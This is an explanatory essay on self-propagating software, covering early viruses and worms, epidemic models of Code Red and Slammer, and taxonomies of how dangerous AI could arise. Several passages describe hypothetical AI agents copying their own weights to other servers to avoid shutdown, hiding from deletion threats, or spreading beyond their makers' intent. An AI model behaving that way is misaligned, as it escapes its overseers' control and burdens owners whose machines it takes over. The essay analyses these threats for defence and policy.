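# Self-propagating and autonomous software as a threat: deliberate release, escape and evolution on the internet

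## What is self-propagating software, and in what sense could it be alive?

Self-propagating software copies itself onto other computers and starts the copies running without a person installing each one. Programmers have written it since about 1980, some out of curiosity and some to do damage. *Cyber life* means software that copies or sustains itself on networks outside anyone's control, whether or not it counts as alive. Since the 1940s, mathematicians, biologists and engineers have asked whether a machine could reproduce, whether its descendants could evolve, and what would justify calling the result alive.

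### The kinds of program involved

A *computer virus* is code that attaches itself to other programs and runs when they run. The Brain virus of January 1986 was the first significant one on personal computers using the MS-DOS operating system. A *worm* needs no host program and spreads from machine to machine over a network without a person having to run it. The usual example is the Internet Worm, or Morris worm, of November 1988, which copied itself onto thousands of machines. Journalists often call both of them viruses, but Eugene Spafford's *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (1994) distinguishes them because a worm leaves existing programs unmodified.

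A *botnet* is a network of hijacked devices, normally under the command of a human operator. The US Department of Defense glossary describes a bot as malicious code that takes control of a computer for an attacker, who can then use the computer to steal data, host malicious content or attack other machines. For example, an operator might order ten thousand hijacked home cameras to flood a website with traffic until it fails.

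The other terms come from AI. A trained AI model consists of a long list of numbers, its *weights*, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion weights. It is an *open-weight model* because anyone can download that file, and OpenAI could not retrieve the copies. *Inference* means running a trained model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answer, and it takes memory and processing power. An *AI agent* is a model joined to software that lets it take actions over many steps. For example, a coding agent working on a program that crashes might read the code, run the tests, edit a file and run the tests again.

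The new programs are far larger than the old ones. Spafford put a typical virus at 200 to 4,000 bytes. The weights of GPT-2, a tiny model by present standards, take up three gigabytes at two bytes each, 750,000 times as much as the largest of those viruses.

### From von Neumann's machine to the computer virus

The mathematician John von Neumann began studying machine reproduction in the late 1940s. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, he hoped that reproduction and evolution might yield machines complex enough to solve hard scientific problems. He started from the puzzle of how a machine could build another as complex as itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of its product plus the equipment to follow it. This suggests that each generation should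 be simpler than the last, yet living things reproduce without this loss. A machine that contains a complete description of itself would also seem to need a description of that description, and so on without end.

By 1948 he had the outline of an answer. Call the building unit A, the copying unit B and the control unit C, and write φ(X) for a tape that describes some machine X. Unit A reads φ(X) and builds X out of loose parts. Unit B duplicates any tape without interpreting it. Unit C runs the other two in order: it has B copy the tape, has A build X from one copy, then attaches another copy to the finished X and releases the pair. Now let X be the machine A + B + C itself:

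(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces a new (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

The regress disappears because the machine uses the tape in two ways. Unit A follows it as instructions and unit B copies it without interpreting it, so the tape never has to contain a description of itself.

Von Neumann required that the machine be able to pass on mutations as well as copy itself, since even a growing crystal copies itself in a trivial way. Suppose the tape also describes another device, D, so that the machine builds D when it reproduces. Every later generation then inherits any accidental change to the description of D, whereas a change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile. Von Neumann finished a detailed design for only one version, laid out on a grid of cells, before he died in 1957. The machine and its tape took up roughly 200,000 cells, and nobody ran even a simplified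 version for about forty years.

Self-replication is far easier on an ordinary computer, because the computer already copies and executes strings of bits. The host supplies most of the machinery, so a virus is little more than a tape of instructions.

In 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, realised in Leonard Adleman's class that a program which placed copies of itself in other programs would spread like a disease. Adleman suggested the name "virus", according to USC Viterbi. The word was already in use for malicious programs (Kopriva, 2024, *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)*), but Cohen's paper of February 1984 gave it a definition. The journal version, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), defines a virus as any program that can alter other programs to include a copy of itself, whether exact or "possibly evolved".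 Cohen traced the spread of viruses to three ordinary features of computing: users share files, whatever passes from one user to a second can pass on to a third, and a computer can treat any data as a program. Isolation was the only policy he could call provably safe, but few users would accept it.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, also showed that perfect detection is impossible. If a detector could always tell correctly whether any given program is a virus, someone could write a program that contains the detector and runs it on itself. If the verdict is "virus", the program infects nothing. If the verdict is "not a virus", it infects another program. The verdict is wrong in both cases, so no such detector can exist. Alan Turing had used the same technique in the 1930s to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

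Cohen's proof rules out only a detector that never misses a virus and never raises a false alarm, over all possible programs. Dropping either requirement changes the difficulty. As Spafford remarks, a program that flags everything catches every virus. Cohen noted that every virus has some scheme that can detect it, and that every scheme has some virus that can evade it. He expected the balance between viruses and detection schemes to shift, and thought that nobody could predict where it would settle except in the simplest cases.

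### Could a worm evolve?

Natural selection requires surprisingly little. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls the result perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the subject:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
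2. Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (heredity).

While these conditions hold, the population changes. They don't require cells, genes or even scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still makes up a growing share of the population. Lewontin also reported experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed bare RNA with raw materials and a copying enzyme. The mixture evolved, though few people would call it alive. Copying errors produced mutant molecules. In the presence of a substance that hinders RNA synthesis, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every minute.

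An ordinary worm has a kind of heredity, since it passes on its code almost perfectly, but it lacks variation because every copy carries the same instructions. If one copy infects a hundred machines and another infects none, the difference comes from where each happened to land, and later copies do not inherit that. Natural selection therefore cannot change the worm, however fast it spreads.

Polymorphic viruses alter or encrypt their code with each copy so that scanners fail to recognise it, but Spafford points out that these changes affect structure and leave function alone. Programmers supplied the variation that mattered. By 1994 some PC viruses had more than a dozen known variants, and people had altered many of them to get past antivirus software. Spafford declines to call this evolution, because the changes came from outside the virus. Lewontin's principles are more permissive, because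 they specify neither the mechanism of inheritance nor the source of variation. On that reading, the viruses and their authors, taken together, did evolve under pressure from the scanners, though the process would have stopped when the authors lost interest.

Cohen thought that people could write programs that evolve, and that the ones harder to detect would tend to survive. He did not believe that a virus would arise spontaneously, an idea he compared to monkeys at keyboards. Von Neumann had observed that the first organism is extremely improbable, but that once it exists and reproduces, the usual rules of probability no longer govern how many there will be. On computers, people have already supplied the improbable first step, and digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves inside a closed experimental system, have evolved from such a start.

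### Are computer viruses alive?

Spafford took a list of nine properties of life from Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin and tested computer viruses against each.

| Property | What counts in favour | Spafford's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern in space and time | A virus is a pattern of instructions, independent of any one machine | It occupies space only if "cyberspace" counts |
| Self-reproduction | It produces copies | The computer does the copying, as a factory might build a machine from blueprints |
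| A stored description of itself | The code serves as the template, much like DNA | None |
| Metabolism | It runs on the computer's electricity | The computer would use the same power without it |
| Interaction with the environment | It alters memory, disks and system settings | None |
| Interdependence of parts | Cutting out a part usually disables it | Someone can reassemble the parts later and it works again |
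| Stability under disturbance | It runs on many different configurations | None |
| Ability to evolve | Many variants exist | Programmers wrote them |
| Growth | The number of infected systems roughly doubled each year | None |

He concluded that computer viruses are not alive, and that no refinement could make them alive without drastically changing the definition of life. Their important shortcomings are in reproduction, metabolism and evolution.

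A test for life that excludes computer viruses because they have no metabolism and depend on a host to copy them seems too strict, since it also excludes biological viruses such as influenza. The biologist Richard Dawkins made roughly this comparison when the physicist Stephen Hawking claimed that computer viruses were a form of life. Dawkins told The Independent that they were about as alive as ordinary viruses, which he described as "not very alive".

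Evolution is the better objection, but Spafford's case rested partly on the hardware of his day. He allowed that someone might program a virus to evolve, but supposed that it would probably be bigger than the operating system it ran on and that too few machines could hold it for evolution to begin. Many machines now run AI models far bigger than any PC operating system of 1994. Although this weakens the argument from size, it doesn't show that anything would evolve.

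Spafford also worried that if a virus is alive, some part of its surroundings must presumably be alive too, and he doubted that life could exist in an otherwise barren ecosystem. The computer scientist David Ackley asks whether anyone really wants to deny that the expanding world of networked computers is artificial life, and proposes to take that naive view seriously and see what follows from it. The two are partly discussing different things, since Spafford is considering a program and Ackley the whole network in which programs run.

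Self-propagating software is a threat whether or not it is alive, since a worm can clog a computer and put it out of use either way. Spafford concluded that viruses are not alive, but he still compared experiments with them to experiments with smallpox or anthrax. He noted that viruses had cost millions of dollars, that experience had shown nobody could recall them, and that some had begun as harmless experiments that got loose. The harm depends on how fast copies appear, what they do, and how fast people remove them. Cohen recognized that if a system keeps running during the clean-up, infected programs can reinfect clean ones, so removal has to outpace reinfection. Of the nine properties in the table, the ability to evolve would make the most difference to defenders, because they could no longer count on facing the same program next month.

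### Copying, adapting and persisting

Software may be able to copy itself, adapt, or persist without an operator, and real programs have these three abilities to different degrees. People who speak of software taking on a life of its own tend to conflate them.

Software copies itself when it produces a working copy on another machine without a person doing the work. A classic worm does this by design. Some botnets spread unaided because their bots carry worm code, while others rely on an operator to find new machines to hijack. An AI agent does not copy itself in normal use. A complete copy requires moving the model's weights, which may run to many gigabytes, onto a machine with enough memory and processing power to run the model. A lighter copy could call a model that runs elsewhere, but whoever runs that model can cut it off.

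Adapting means changing behaviour to suit new circumstances. A classic worm hardly adapts. Its author fixed its methods before release, so once owners patch the holes it uses, it has no others to try. A botnet adapts through its operator, who can send out new instructions or new code. An AI agent adapts on its own within a task. When a command fails, it can read the error message and try something else. This is closer to learning than to evolution, because the model's weights stay the same and a later copy of the agent gains nothing from the episode unless it receives some record of it.

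Software persists without an operator if it continues to exist when nobody maintains or directs it. Old, crude programs do this best. Spafford judged that several hundred viruses were so well established by 1994 that they would go on spreading for years even if nobody wrote another. A worm likewise needs only a supply of vulnerable machines. A botnet whose operator has gone may leave its code on thousands of devices, but most of them sit idle without commands. The network then shrinks as owners replace or clean their equipment, unless the bots also spread like worms. An ordinary AI agent is the most dependent on people, because it stops when the person paying for its processors switches it off or the money runs out.

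An *AI worm* is a worm that uses an AI model to decide how to spread to each new machine. It would combine a worm's ability to copy itself with an agent's ability to adapt. Its ability to persist would depend largely on whether it kept reaching machines that could run the model, a constraint that did not apply to a 4,000-byte virus.

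## In what ways could such software come to exist?

Software could come to copy or sustain itself outside anyone's control by four main routes. In *deliberate release*, a person or state releases self-spreading software to do harm. In *accidental escape*, software spreads or acts beyond the limits its makers intended because they made an error. In *rogue replication*, an AI agent copies and sustains itself by its own actions, against its operators' wishes or without them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has written a threat model for this route. In *unplanned evolution*, copying, variation and selection produce persistent software that nobody designed.

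The routes differ in whether anyone meant the software to spread, whether anyone meant it to do harm, and how it comes to behave differently when circumstances change.

| Route | Who intended the spreading? | Who intended the harm? | Where does adaptation come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | The person or state that released it | The same person or state | The designer, who may send updates, plus the program's own reasoning if it is an AI worm |
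| Accidental escape | Nobody intended it to spread this far | Nobody, unless the makers were building a weapon | The designer, or the program's own reasoning if it runs an AI model |
| Rogue replication | The AI agent, but no person | Possibly nobody, since the agent may do harm as a means to something else | The program's own reasoning |
| Unplanned evolution | Nobody | Nobody | Selection among copies that differ |

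In the table, a copy that an AI agent makes of itself counts as "intended" if making it was a step in a plan that the agent worked out, whether or not the agent has anything like a desire. For example, an agent might copy its weights to a second machine because it expects the first to shut down before it finishes a task.

Accidental escape and rogue replication can look alike because software gets out in both. Suppose engineers are testing whether an agent can copy itself inside a closed network. If they leave the network open by mistake and the agent follows its instructions onto the internet, the escape is accidental. It would be rogue replication if they had given the agent an unrelated task and it found a way out and copied itself elsewhere. Many real cases would probably fall in between, with a faulty barrier and an agent that searched for the fault. The more of the escape route the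 agent had to work out for itself, the closer the case is to rogue replication.

Evolution, unlike rogue replication, does not require software that can reason. The World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* (2018) describes a scenario in which people give programs the ability to hide, copy and modify themselves, adding each ability for some useful purpose, until the programs evolve on their own.

The four rows are common combinations of answers, but some cases fit none of them. In 1995 the biologist Tom Ray proposed a networked version of Tierra, his system of self-copying programs, in which digital organisms could roam the internet and evolve, according to *Artificial Life and the Web* (2014). Ray planned the spreading, intended no harm, and left the adaptation to selection. If the organisms had spread beyond the machines set aside for them, the result would have counted as accidental escape, but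 with selection in the last column.

### The term "cyber life"

"Cyber life" has no established technical meaning. It was the name of a British company of the late 1990s that developed the Creatures games, in which players bred animals with digital genes. Kember (2003) discusses the company in *Cyberfeminism and Artificial Life*, under the heading of selling artificial life.

Researchers use the terms *artificial life* and *digital life* for related things. *Artificial life* is the broader term, and *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) counts computer viruses as a form of it. *Digital life* is a research field that studies self-copying programs in experimental systems such as Tierra and its successor Avida. Computer viruses directly inspired that field, according to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*. But an Avida population runs inside a program that the experimenter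 can stop at any time, so neither term implies the loss of control that defines cyber life as the term is used here.

### Yampolskiy's pathways

Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorts AI systems by what made them dangerous and by whether this happened before or after people put them into use. The four causes and two stages give eight pathways, labelled a to h.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
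|---|---|---|
| On purpose | (a) Someone builds malicious software or sabotages a project from inside | (b) Someone hacks a finished system, gives it criminal orders or frees it from a laboratory |
| By mistake | (c) The designers leave a bug or give the system the wrong goal | (d) Hidden flaws come to light, or a user gives a disastrous command |
| Environment | (e) The system arrives complete from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | (f) A cosmic ray or a hardware defect flips a bit |
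| Independently | (g) A self-improving system develops goals of its own | (h) A more advanced one removes its safeguards or hides its intentions |

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that combines many lists of AI risks, used this scheme as the starting point for its classification of causes. Its compilers found the scheme simple and comprehensive, and the paper that presented it was the fifth most cited of those they identified.

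Deliberate release fits the first row of the scheme. Pathway b is useful here because it covers software that was not built as a weapon but is later turned into one, for example if an attacker gives a well-behaved agent a new goal. Yampolskiy also imagines activists who free an unsafe system from a laboratory because they believe that all intelligent beings should be free. They would intend the release but not the harm, which is another combination the four routes omit.

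Accidental escape belongs mostly in the second row. Rogue replication is harder to place, because Yampolskiy defines internal causes as changes that a system makes to itself, and an agent that copies its weights exactly has not changed itself. It would therefore go under mistakes, where he puts systems that resist being shut down and systems that seek extra computing resources regardless of the consequences. Treating the agent's behaviour as its designers' mistake makes sense for assigning blame, but defenders face a very different problem when a program actively searches for a way out than when it escapes by accident.

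Yampolskiy does not cover unplanned evolution. He compares a flipped bit to a mutation, but he is describing a single system that turns unfriendly when one bit changes, whereas Lewontin's principles require a varied population. When he writes that a system may evolve, he usually means that it rewrites itself.

Yampolskiy's division into before and after deployment also works poorly for self-spreading software. A test program that escapes from a laboratory is on the internet before anyone has deployed it. A more useful dividing line would be the moment when nobody can stop every copy any longer. Yampolskiy concedes that real cases are less clear-cut than his table, and that the two stages are hard to separate for self-improving systems.

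*Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) points out that his scheme includes pathways regardless of how likely they are or how much damage they might do. A message from space therefore has its own cell, just as malware does. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) kept only the categories of purpose and mistake, because it dealt with kinds of failure that had already occurred. That shorter list is easier to apply, but it has no separate category for a program that escapes on its own or for one that evolves.

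In his conclusion, Yampolskiy ranks AI made malevolent on purpose as the most dangerous kind, because a malicious designer can build in every other kind of failure as well. This is a reasonable argument about the worst case if the designer knows how to produce those failures, but it doesn't establish how often each cause will occur. Many malicious designers also have reasons to hold back. An extortionist needs victims who can still pay, and a government would want to avoid shutting down its own hospitals.

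### Turchin and Denkenberger's classification

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that different catastrophes dominate at different stages of AI development. They distinguish narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks, from "young AI", which is slightly above human level and has begun to improve itself, and "mature AI", which has taken over the world. They also classify catastrophes by whether the agency behind them lies with people, the AI, the relationship between them, many interacting agents, or nobody. People can use the AI's power to estimate how long they have to prepare, and the location of agency to decide where to aim prevention.

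Under human agency, Turchin and Denkenberger distinguish error and terror from a third category, people who knowingly accept a small chance of disaster for personal gain, such as a scientist who runs a dangerous experiment because success would bring fame. None of the four routes covers this case. If a self-copying program escapes from a laboratory that tested it knowing it might get out, the escape is accidental, but it differs from an honest mistake because the laboratory knew the risk. Punishing recklessness could deter such a laboratory more easily than it could prevent a mistake by someone unaware of the danger.

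Their "narrow AI virus" closely resembles an AI worm. It would adapt to several types of hardware, write convincing emails to trick people into installing it, and perhaps find software vulnerabilities better than any human, all without general intelligence or the ability to improve itself. They think it could cause a global catastrophe if it affected machines across the world, or a few sufficiently powerful ones, such as the control systems of nuclear weapons. A virus that affected only one kind of target probably would not cause human extinction. They worry more about one that could enter almost any computer, or about many viruses appearing at once.

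They also describe ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) that would use its takings to pay people to install it on other computers and write new features for it. The four-route table does not include this source of adaptation. Spafford's virus writers altered viruses for their own reasons, whereas this program would pay people to alter it.

In Turchin and Denkenberger's scheme, the closest category to rogue replication is "hidden AI", an AI that has escaped onto the internet but lacks the power to take over. They treat this as a passing stage on the way to world domination. They expect humans to pursue the AI, and its former owners might create a second AI from the same code to pursue it too. The scheme has no obvious place for a mediocre agent that escapes, never becomes much more capable and keeps running for years.

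Turchin and Denkenberger place evolution late, when a world-ruling AI breaks down and the robots it controlled carry on without supervision. They also give one small example from the past, reporting that a self-replicating rule killed Eurisko, a 1980s program they describe as the first self-improving AI. The rule spread only inside that program, which is far from a population living on the internet.

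The scheme covers only human extinction and the end of civilisation, so it leaves out most of the damage that cyber life might do. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sets a similar threshold, covering events that kill all or almost all humans. A worm that cost billions but killed nobody would appear in neither. Turchin and Denkenberger also leave the relative probability of the risks to future work, and they do not say who would create an AI virus, remarking only that virus creators have never been in short supply.

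### One agent, four histories

Suppose an investigator finds the same kind of program, an open-weight model with a few tools, on several hundred servers in a dozen countries. It looks for poorly protected machines with enough memory, installs itself there and starts again. The servers' owners pay for the processing without knowing it. *A Mutating AI Powered Virus* (geohot, 2026) describes a similar scenario, in which one model brings a bigger one online on a rented machine at a company's expense. Digital Watch's *Study warns of self-replicating AI malware using real-time reasoning* reports that researchers have already tested a worm that ran AI models on the systems it infected.

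A single copy of the program might look the same whether it was released deliberately, escaped or evolved. Investigators therefore have to reconstruct the program's history from the earliest infected machines, their logs and the differences between copies.

If someone released the program deliberately, an investigator might find a list of targets, a hidden channel for orders, or a function that destroys files on a set date. The first infections might appear in several places at once, on machines rented under false names. The program's author can be prosecuted if the police can identify and arrest them. If the author is a government, other governments can threaten sanctions or retaliation, but they first have to establish who did it. Dubber and Lazar (2025) point out that offensive cyber tools are cheap and their use is easy to deny. Their paper, *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute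 a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, studies AI agents that would plan and carry out military cyber operations by themselves.

Software that escaped by accident would be traceable to a laboratory or company. The code might still contain test addresses, a failed limit on the number of copies, and perhaps an off switch. Its developers would know how it works and have every reason to want it gone. A law could require them to contain such tests properly and pay for any damage. The threat of punishment can make people more careful beforehand, but it can't deter the release itself, because nobody chose it. It may even do harm afterwards, if the laboratory stays silent for a week for fear of having to pay.

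In a case of rogue replication, the first machine involved might belong to a firm that used an AI agent for routine database work. Its logs would contain an ordinary request, followed by the commands the agent used to copy its own weights to another server. An investigator would find no earlier version of the spreading code, because the agent wrote it during the task. A law could apply to the developer who trained the model and the firm that ran it. When an AI pursues its goals competently but against human interests, Turchin and Denkenberger would blame safety researchers or the organisation that built the AI without doing enough safety research.

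A court can't imprison several hundred copies of a program. Threatening to delete the agent itself would matter only if it could understand the threat and needed to keep running to carry out its plans. Even then, it might respond by hiding better.

Self-propagating software could evolve without anyone planning it. It might begin as an office assistant whose users copy its settings from one machine to another, changing a line here and there. People would copy the versions that kept running, and at some point a version would begin to install itself. Copies on different servers would vary, and many would carry leftover code that no longer did anything. There would be no one to punish or threaten, but a law could still require the owners of servers to secure and clean them. This fits Turchin and Denkenberger's view that when harm comes from many agents interacting, prevention has to apply to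 society as a whole.

The evidence could also mislead investigators. Yampolskiy warns that people may create malicious AI to commit crimes while shielding themselves from legal responsibility. Someone who released a worm on purpose would have good reason to plant logs that made it look as if an agent had acted alone. A company that carelessly let software escape during a test might also want investigators to believe this.

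### How one route turns into another

Whichever route the software took to get loose, its situation can change afterwards. If police arrest the group behind a worm and seize the computers that sent it orders, any copies that don't need orders will keep spreading, and the arrests will have removed the only people who might have recalled them. Some governments might want a weapon that outlives them. Dubber and Lazar suggest that states could build a "cyber dead hand", an automated system that retaliates if an enemy destroys the leadership or cuts the country off from the network. They expect it to appeal especially to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. After such a system triggered, there might be no government left to threaten or bargain with.

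A weapon may also spread further than its makers intended. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a virus that a state builds to attack an enemy's infrastructure and that later strikes the whole world. The initial release would be deliberate, but the spread beyond the target country might be accidental. Dubber and Lazar raise the same possibility for military agents, and add that one might escape during development by copying itself elsewhere.

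A group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed, and Dubber and Lazar cite the leak as evidence that advanced cyber weapons spread quickly and unpredictably to criminals and extremists. The leak is good evidence that secret tools get out, but weaker evidence about software that runs by itself, because people chose to use these tools to break into computers. An AI agent could be easier to pass on in one respect, since Dubber and Lazar argue that someone could rebuild such a weapon from the model's weights alone.

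Criminals could also repurpose a test program that had escaped from a laboratory. If they found a copy on a hijacked server, they would have a working method of spreading without having to develop one, and could add a demand for money and release the program again. The laboratory would still be responsible for the first escape, but its off switch might not work on the new version. Investigators would then face an accidental escape and a deliberate release at the same time, with much of the same code in both.

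After its release, an agent might also acquire the ability to copy itself. Its makers might build it to attack one network under orders and give it no means of spreading. Dubber and Lazar suggest that its planning component could determine that copies elsewhere would make the mission more likely to succeed. If the makers had not wanted it to copy itself, a deliberate release would have turned into rogue replication, even though the agent was still pursuing the goal they gave it.

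A released worm might also begin to evolve, though this is more speculative. An AI worm that rewrote its tools and passed the new versions to its copies would supply the variation that an ordinary worm lacks. Selection would then favour whatever helped copies spread and avoid removal, regardless of what the author had wanted. Suppose some copies of an extortion worm lost the code that demands money. Their victims would have less reason to notice the infection and remove it, so these copies might come to outnumber the rest even though they earned the author nothing.

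## What did computer worms before AI show about speed and control?

Most measurements of runaway software come from worms that contained no AI. Network researchers recorded several of the largest outbreaks as they happened. The worms usually spread faster than people could respond, but all of them stopped growing, some because they ran out of machines to infect and others because of something their authors had put in the code.

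### How fast a worm spreads

In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) built a simple model of how a worm spreads, using data from Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. They assumed that infected machines pick targets at random across the whole internet, that all infected machines work equally fast, and that nobody repairs anything during the outbreak. In the model, N is the number of vulnerable machines and a is the share of them that is infected. K is the number of machines that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected.

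At any moment there are N a infected machines. Each would infect K others per hour, except that a share a of the vulnerable machines it finds already has the worm, so it infects only K (1 − a). In a short time dt the number of infected machines therefore grows by

N da = (N a) K (1 − a) dt,

and dividing both sides by N dt gives

da/dt = K a (1 − a).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes an epidemic in a finite population where everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else. Its solution is a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))), where T is the time when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines.

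Early on, 1 − a is close to 1, so the infected share, a, grows exponentially and doubles every ln 2 / K hours. Staniford and colleagues fitted the curve to Code Red's traffic and got K = 1.8 per hour, which gives an early doubling time of 23 minutes. Growth is fastest when half the vulnerable machines are infected, then slows as more attempts reach machines that already have the worm. With K = 1.8, going from 1% to 50% of the vulnerable machines takes about two and a half hours, and going from 50% to 99% takes just as long.

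K equals the number of probes an infected machine sends per hour, multiplied by the chance that a random address belongs to a vulnerable machine. If owners patch half of the vulnerable machines before the outbreak, K halves and the doubling time doubles.

### Adding the clean-up

The equation gives the infected share no way to fall. A 2001 post on the Security Incidents mailing list discussed models in which people cure infected machines at a steady rate and the machines then become vulnerable again. This suits Code Red, since restarting a machine removed the worm but left the hole open. If people clean a fraction δ of the infected machines per hour, the equation becomes

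da/dt = K a (1 − a) − δ a.

A machine now stays infected for 1/δ hours on average. Early in the outbreak it infects K others in each of those hours, so the average number of new infections it causes before someone cleans it, the *reproduction number*, is

R = K / δ.

The worm spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Suppose machines stay infected for five hours on average, so δ is 0.2. With Code Red's K of 1.8, R is 9. The infected share levels off at 1 − 1/R, or 89%, where new infections and cleaning balance. To bring R below 1 by cleaning alone, owners would have to remove each infection within 33 minutes on average, around the clock.

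Patching works better because it permanently removes a machine from the pool that the worm can infect. If a share s of the original pool is still open to infection, each infected machine causes sR new infections, so the outbreak shrinks once s falls below 1/R. In the same example, that happens when eight in nine machines are already infected or immune.

### The Morris worm

The first network worms were meant to be useful. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) reports that John Shoch and Jon Hupp of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto wrote five in 1982 for jobs such as posting announcements. Researchers dropped the idea when they realised how serious a malfunction could be.

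Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his 99-line worm at 18:00 on 2 November 1988. He wanted it to spread widely without anyone noticing, so he had it check whether a machine was already running a copy and normally stop if it was. An administrator could have kept the worm out by making a machine falsely report that it already had a copy, so Morris made the worm ignore such reports one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would make this check, and machines accumulated copies until they stopped working. The growth equation doesn't capture this damage because it counts a machine as infected once, however many copies it is running.

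At 00:34 the next morning, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted a warning that there might be a virus loose on the internet. His message included instructions for stopping the worm, but they reached most administrators too late because the worm had clogged the network. Morris released the program on purpose but misjudged what it would do, so the incident was closer to an accidental escape than to a deliberate attack.

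Nobody knows how many machines the Morris worm infected. The usual estimate is 10% of the internet's computers, often given as 6,000 out of 60,000. A 2001 message on the NANOG mailing list, *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, repeats the 10% figure. Paul Graham, a programmer and friend of Morris, later wrote that he was present when someone came up with this number by guessing the size of the internet and then guessing that the worm had infected a tenth of it. The true number of infected machines was probably in the thousands, but the percentage is unreliable.

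### Code Red

By 2001 researchers could count infections much better by watching large blocks of unused internet addresses, where almost any incoming traffic had to come from a worm or from someone looking for weaknesses.

The first version of Code Red appeared around 12 July and spread slowly, because a programming error made every copy try the same list of addresses. A corrected version began to spread on 19 July. It infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, and over 2,000 a minute at its peak. It stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to spread only until the 19th of each month and then to attack the White House website. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, note that this attack was trivially easy to disable and that the worm did no significant damage to the machines it infected, and they thought the internet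 had been lucky.

Microsoft had offered a patch since 26 June. Moore, Shannon and claffy tested ten thousand of the infected machines every day from 24 July to see who had installed it. The patched share rose by only about 1.5% a day in the last week of July, even though news reports widely warned that the worm would return on 1 August. It did return, because machines with wrong clocks had kept it going, and the patched share rose from 32% to 64% only after that. Many owners probably did not know that the warnings applied to them. Active infections rose at about eight in the morning and fell in the evening, which suggests that many of the web servers were office computers that people switched off when they went home.

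It is unclear how much the patching had achieved by 1 August. Staniford and colleagues found that K had dropped to 0.7, which would mean that fewer than 40% as many machines were vulnerable as in July. But Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses on the first day of the second outbreak, 77% of the July total. Their survey found that 32% of machines had been patched, which left 68% vulnerable, a figure between the other two. Staniford and colleagues' model probably exaggerates the effect of patching, because it attributes the whole drop in K to a fall in the number of vulnerable machines.

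An unrelated worm called Code Red II used the same weakness as Code Red and competed with it for machines until October 2001, when Code Red II shut down as programmed. The original Code Red kept returning every month, stronger each time, and Staniford and colleagues could not explain why.

### Slammer

The worm Slammer, also called Sapphire, attacked Microsoft database software and began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that it infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted almost 75,000 infected addresses and believed that the real number was higher. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data, so an infected machine did not have to wait for each target to reply, as it did with the earlier worm Code Red. It could send out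 copies as fast as its connection allowed, on average about 4,000 a second.

The paper reports that the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute and that each copy infected about seven machines a minute. These figures are inconsistent. At an infection rate (K) of seven per minute, the doubling time, ln 2 / K, is 5.9 seconds. The 8.5 seconds matches 1/K, which is the time the worm would need to grow by a factor of about 2.7. The paper's 37-minute doubling time for Code Red is also longer than the 23 minutes implied by a K of 1.8 per hour. A rough check supports the slower growth for Slammer. If 75,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses were vulnerable, a copy sending 4,000 random probes a second would find about 4.2 new machines a minute, which gives a doubling time of ten seconds. A larger vulnerable population would make it shorter.

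On any of these numbers, owners could have kept R below 1 by cleaning only if they had cleaned each infected machine within about 9 to 14 seconds. Many sites began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is quick by human standards. The blocks relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

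Slammer's traffic overloaded networks and knocked database servers out of operation, although the worm contained no code meant to do harm. A follow-up article, Moore, Paxson and colleagues' *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), reports that airlines cancelled flights and that the worm disrupted cash machines at Bank of America and data-entry terminals for emergency calls in Bellevue, Washington. After about three minutes, the worm's copies were competing for the same bandwidth, which slowed its spread. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. Nobody found out who wrote Slammer or which machine it started from.

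Slammer still sent most of its probes to addresses without a vulnerable machine. In a simulation by some of the same researchers, which Granneman quotes in *The math behind Flash Worms*, a similar worm started with a complete list of its targets and reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. That is best read as an upper limit on speed, since an attacker would first have to compile the list without alarming anyone.

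### Mirai and WannaCry

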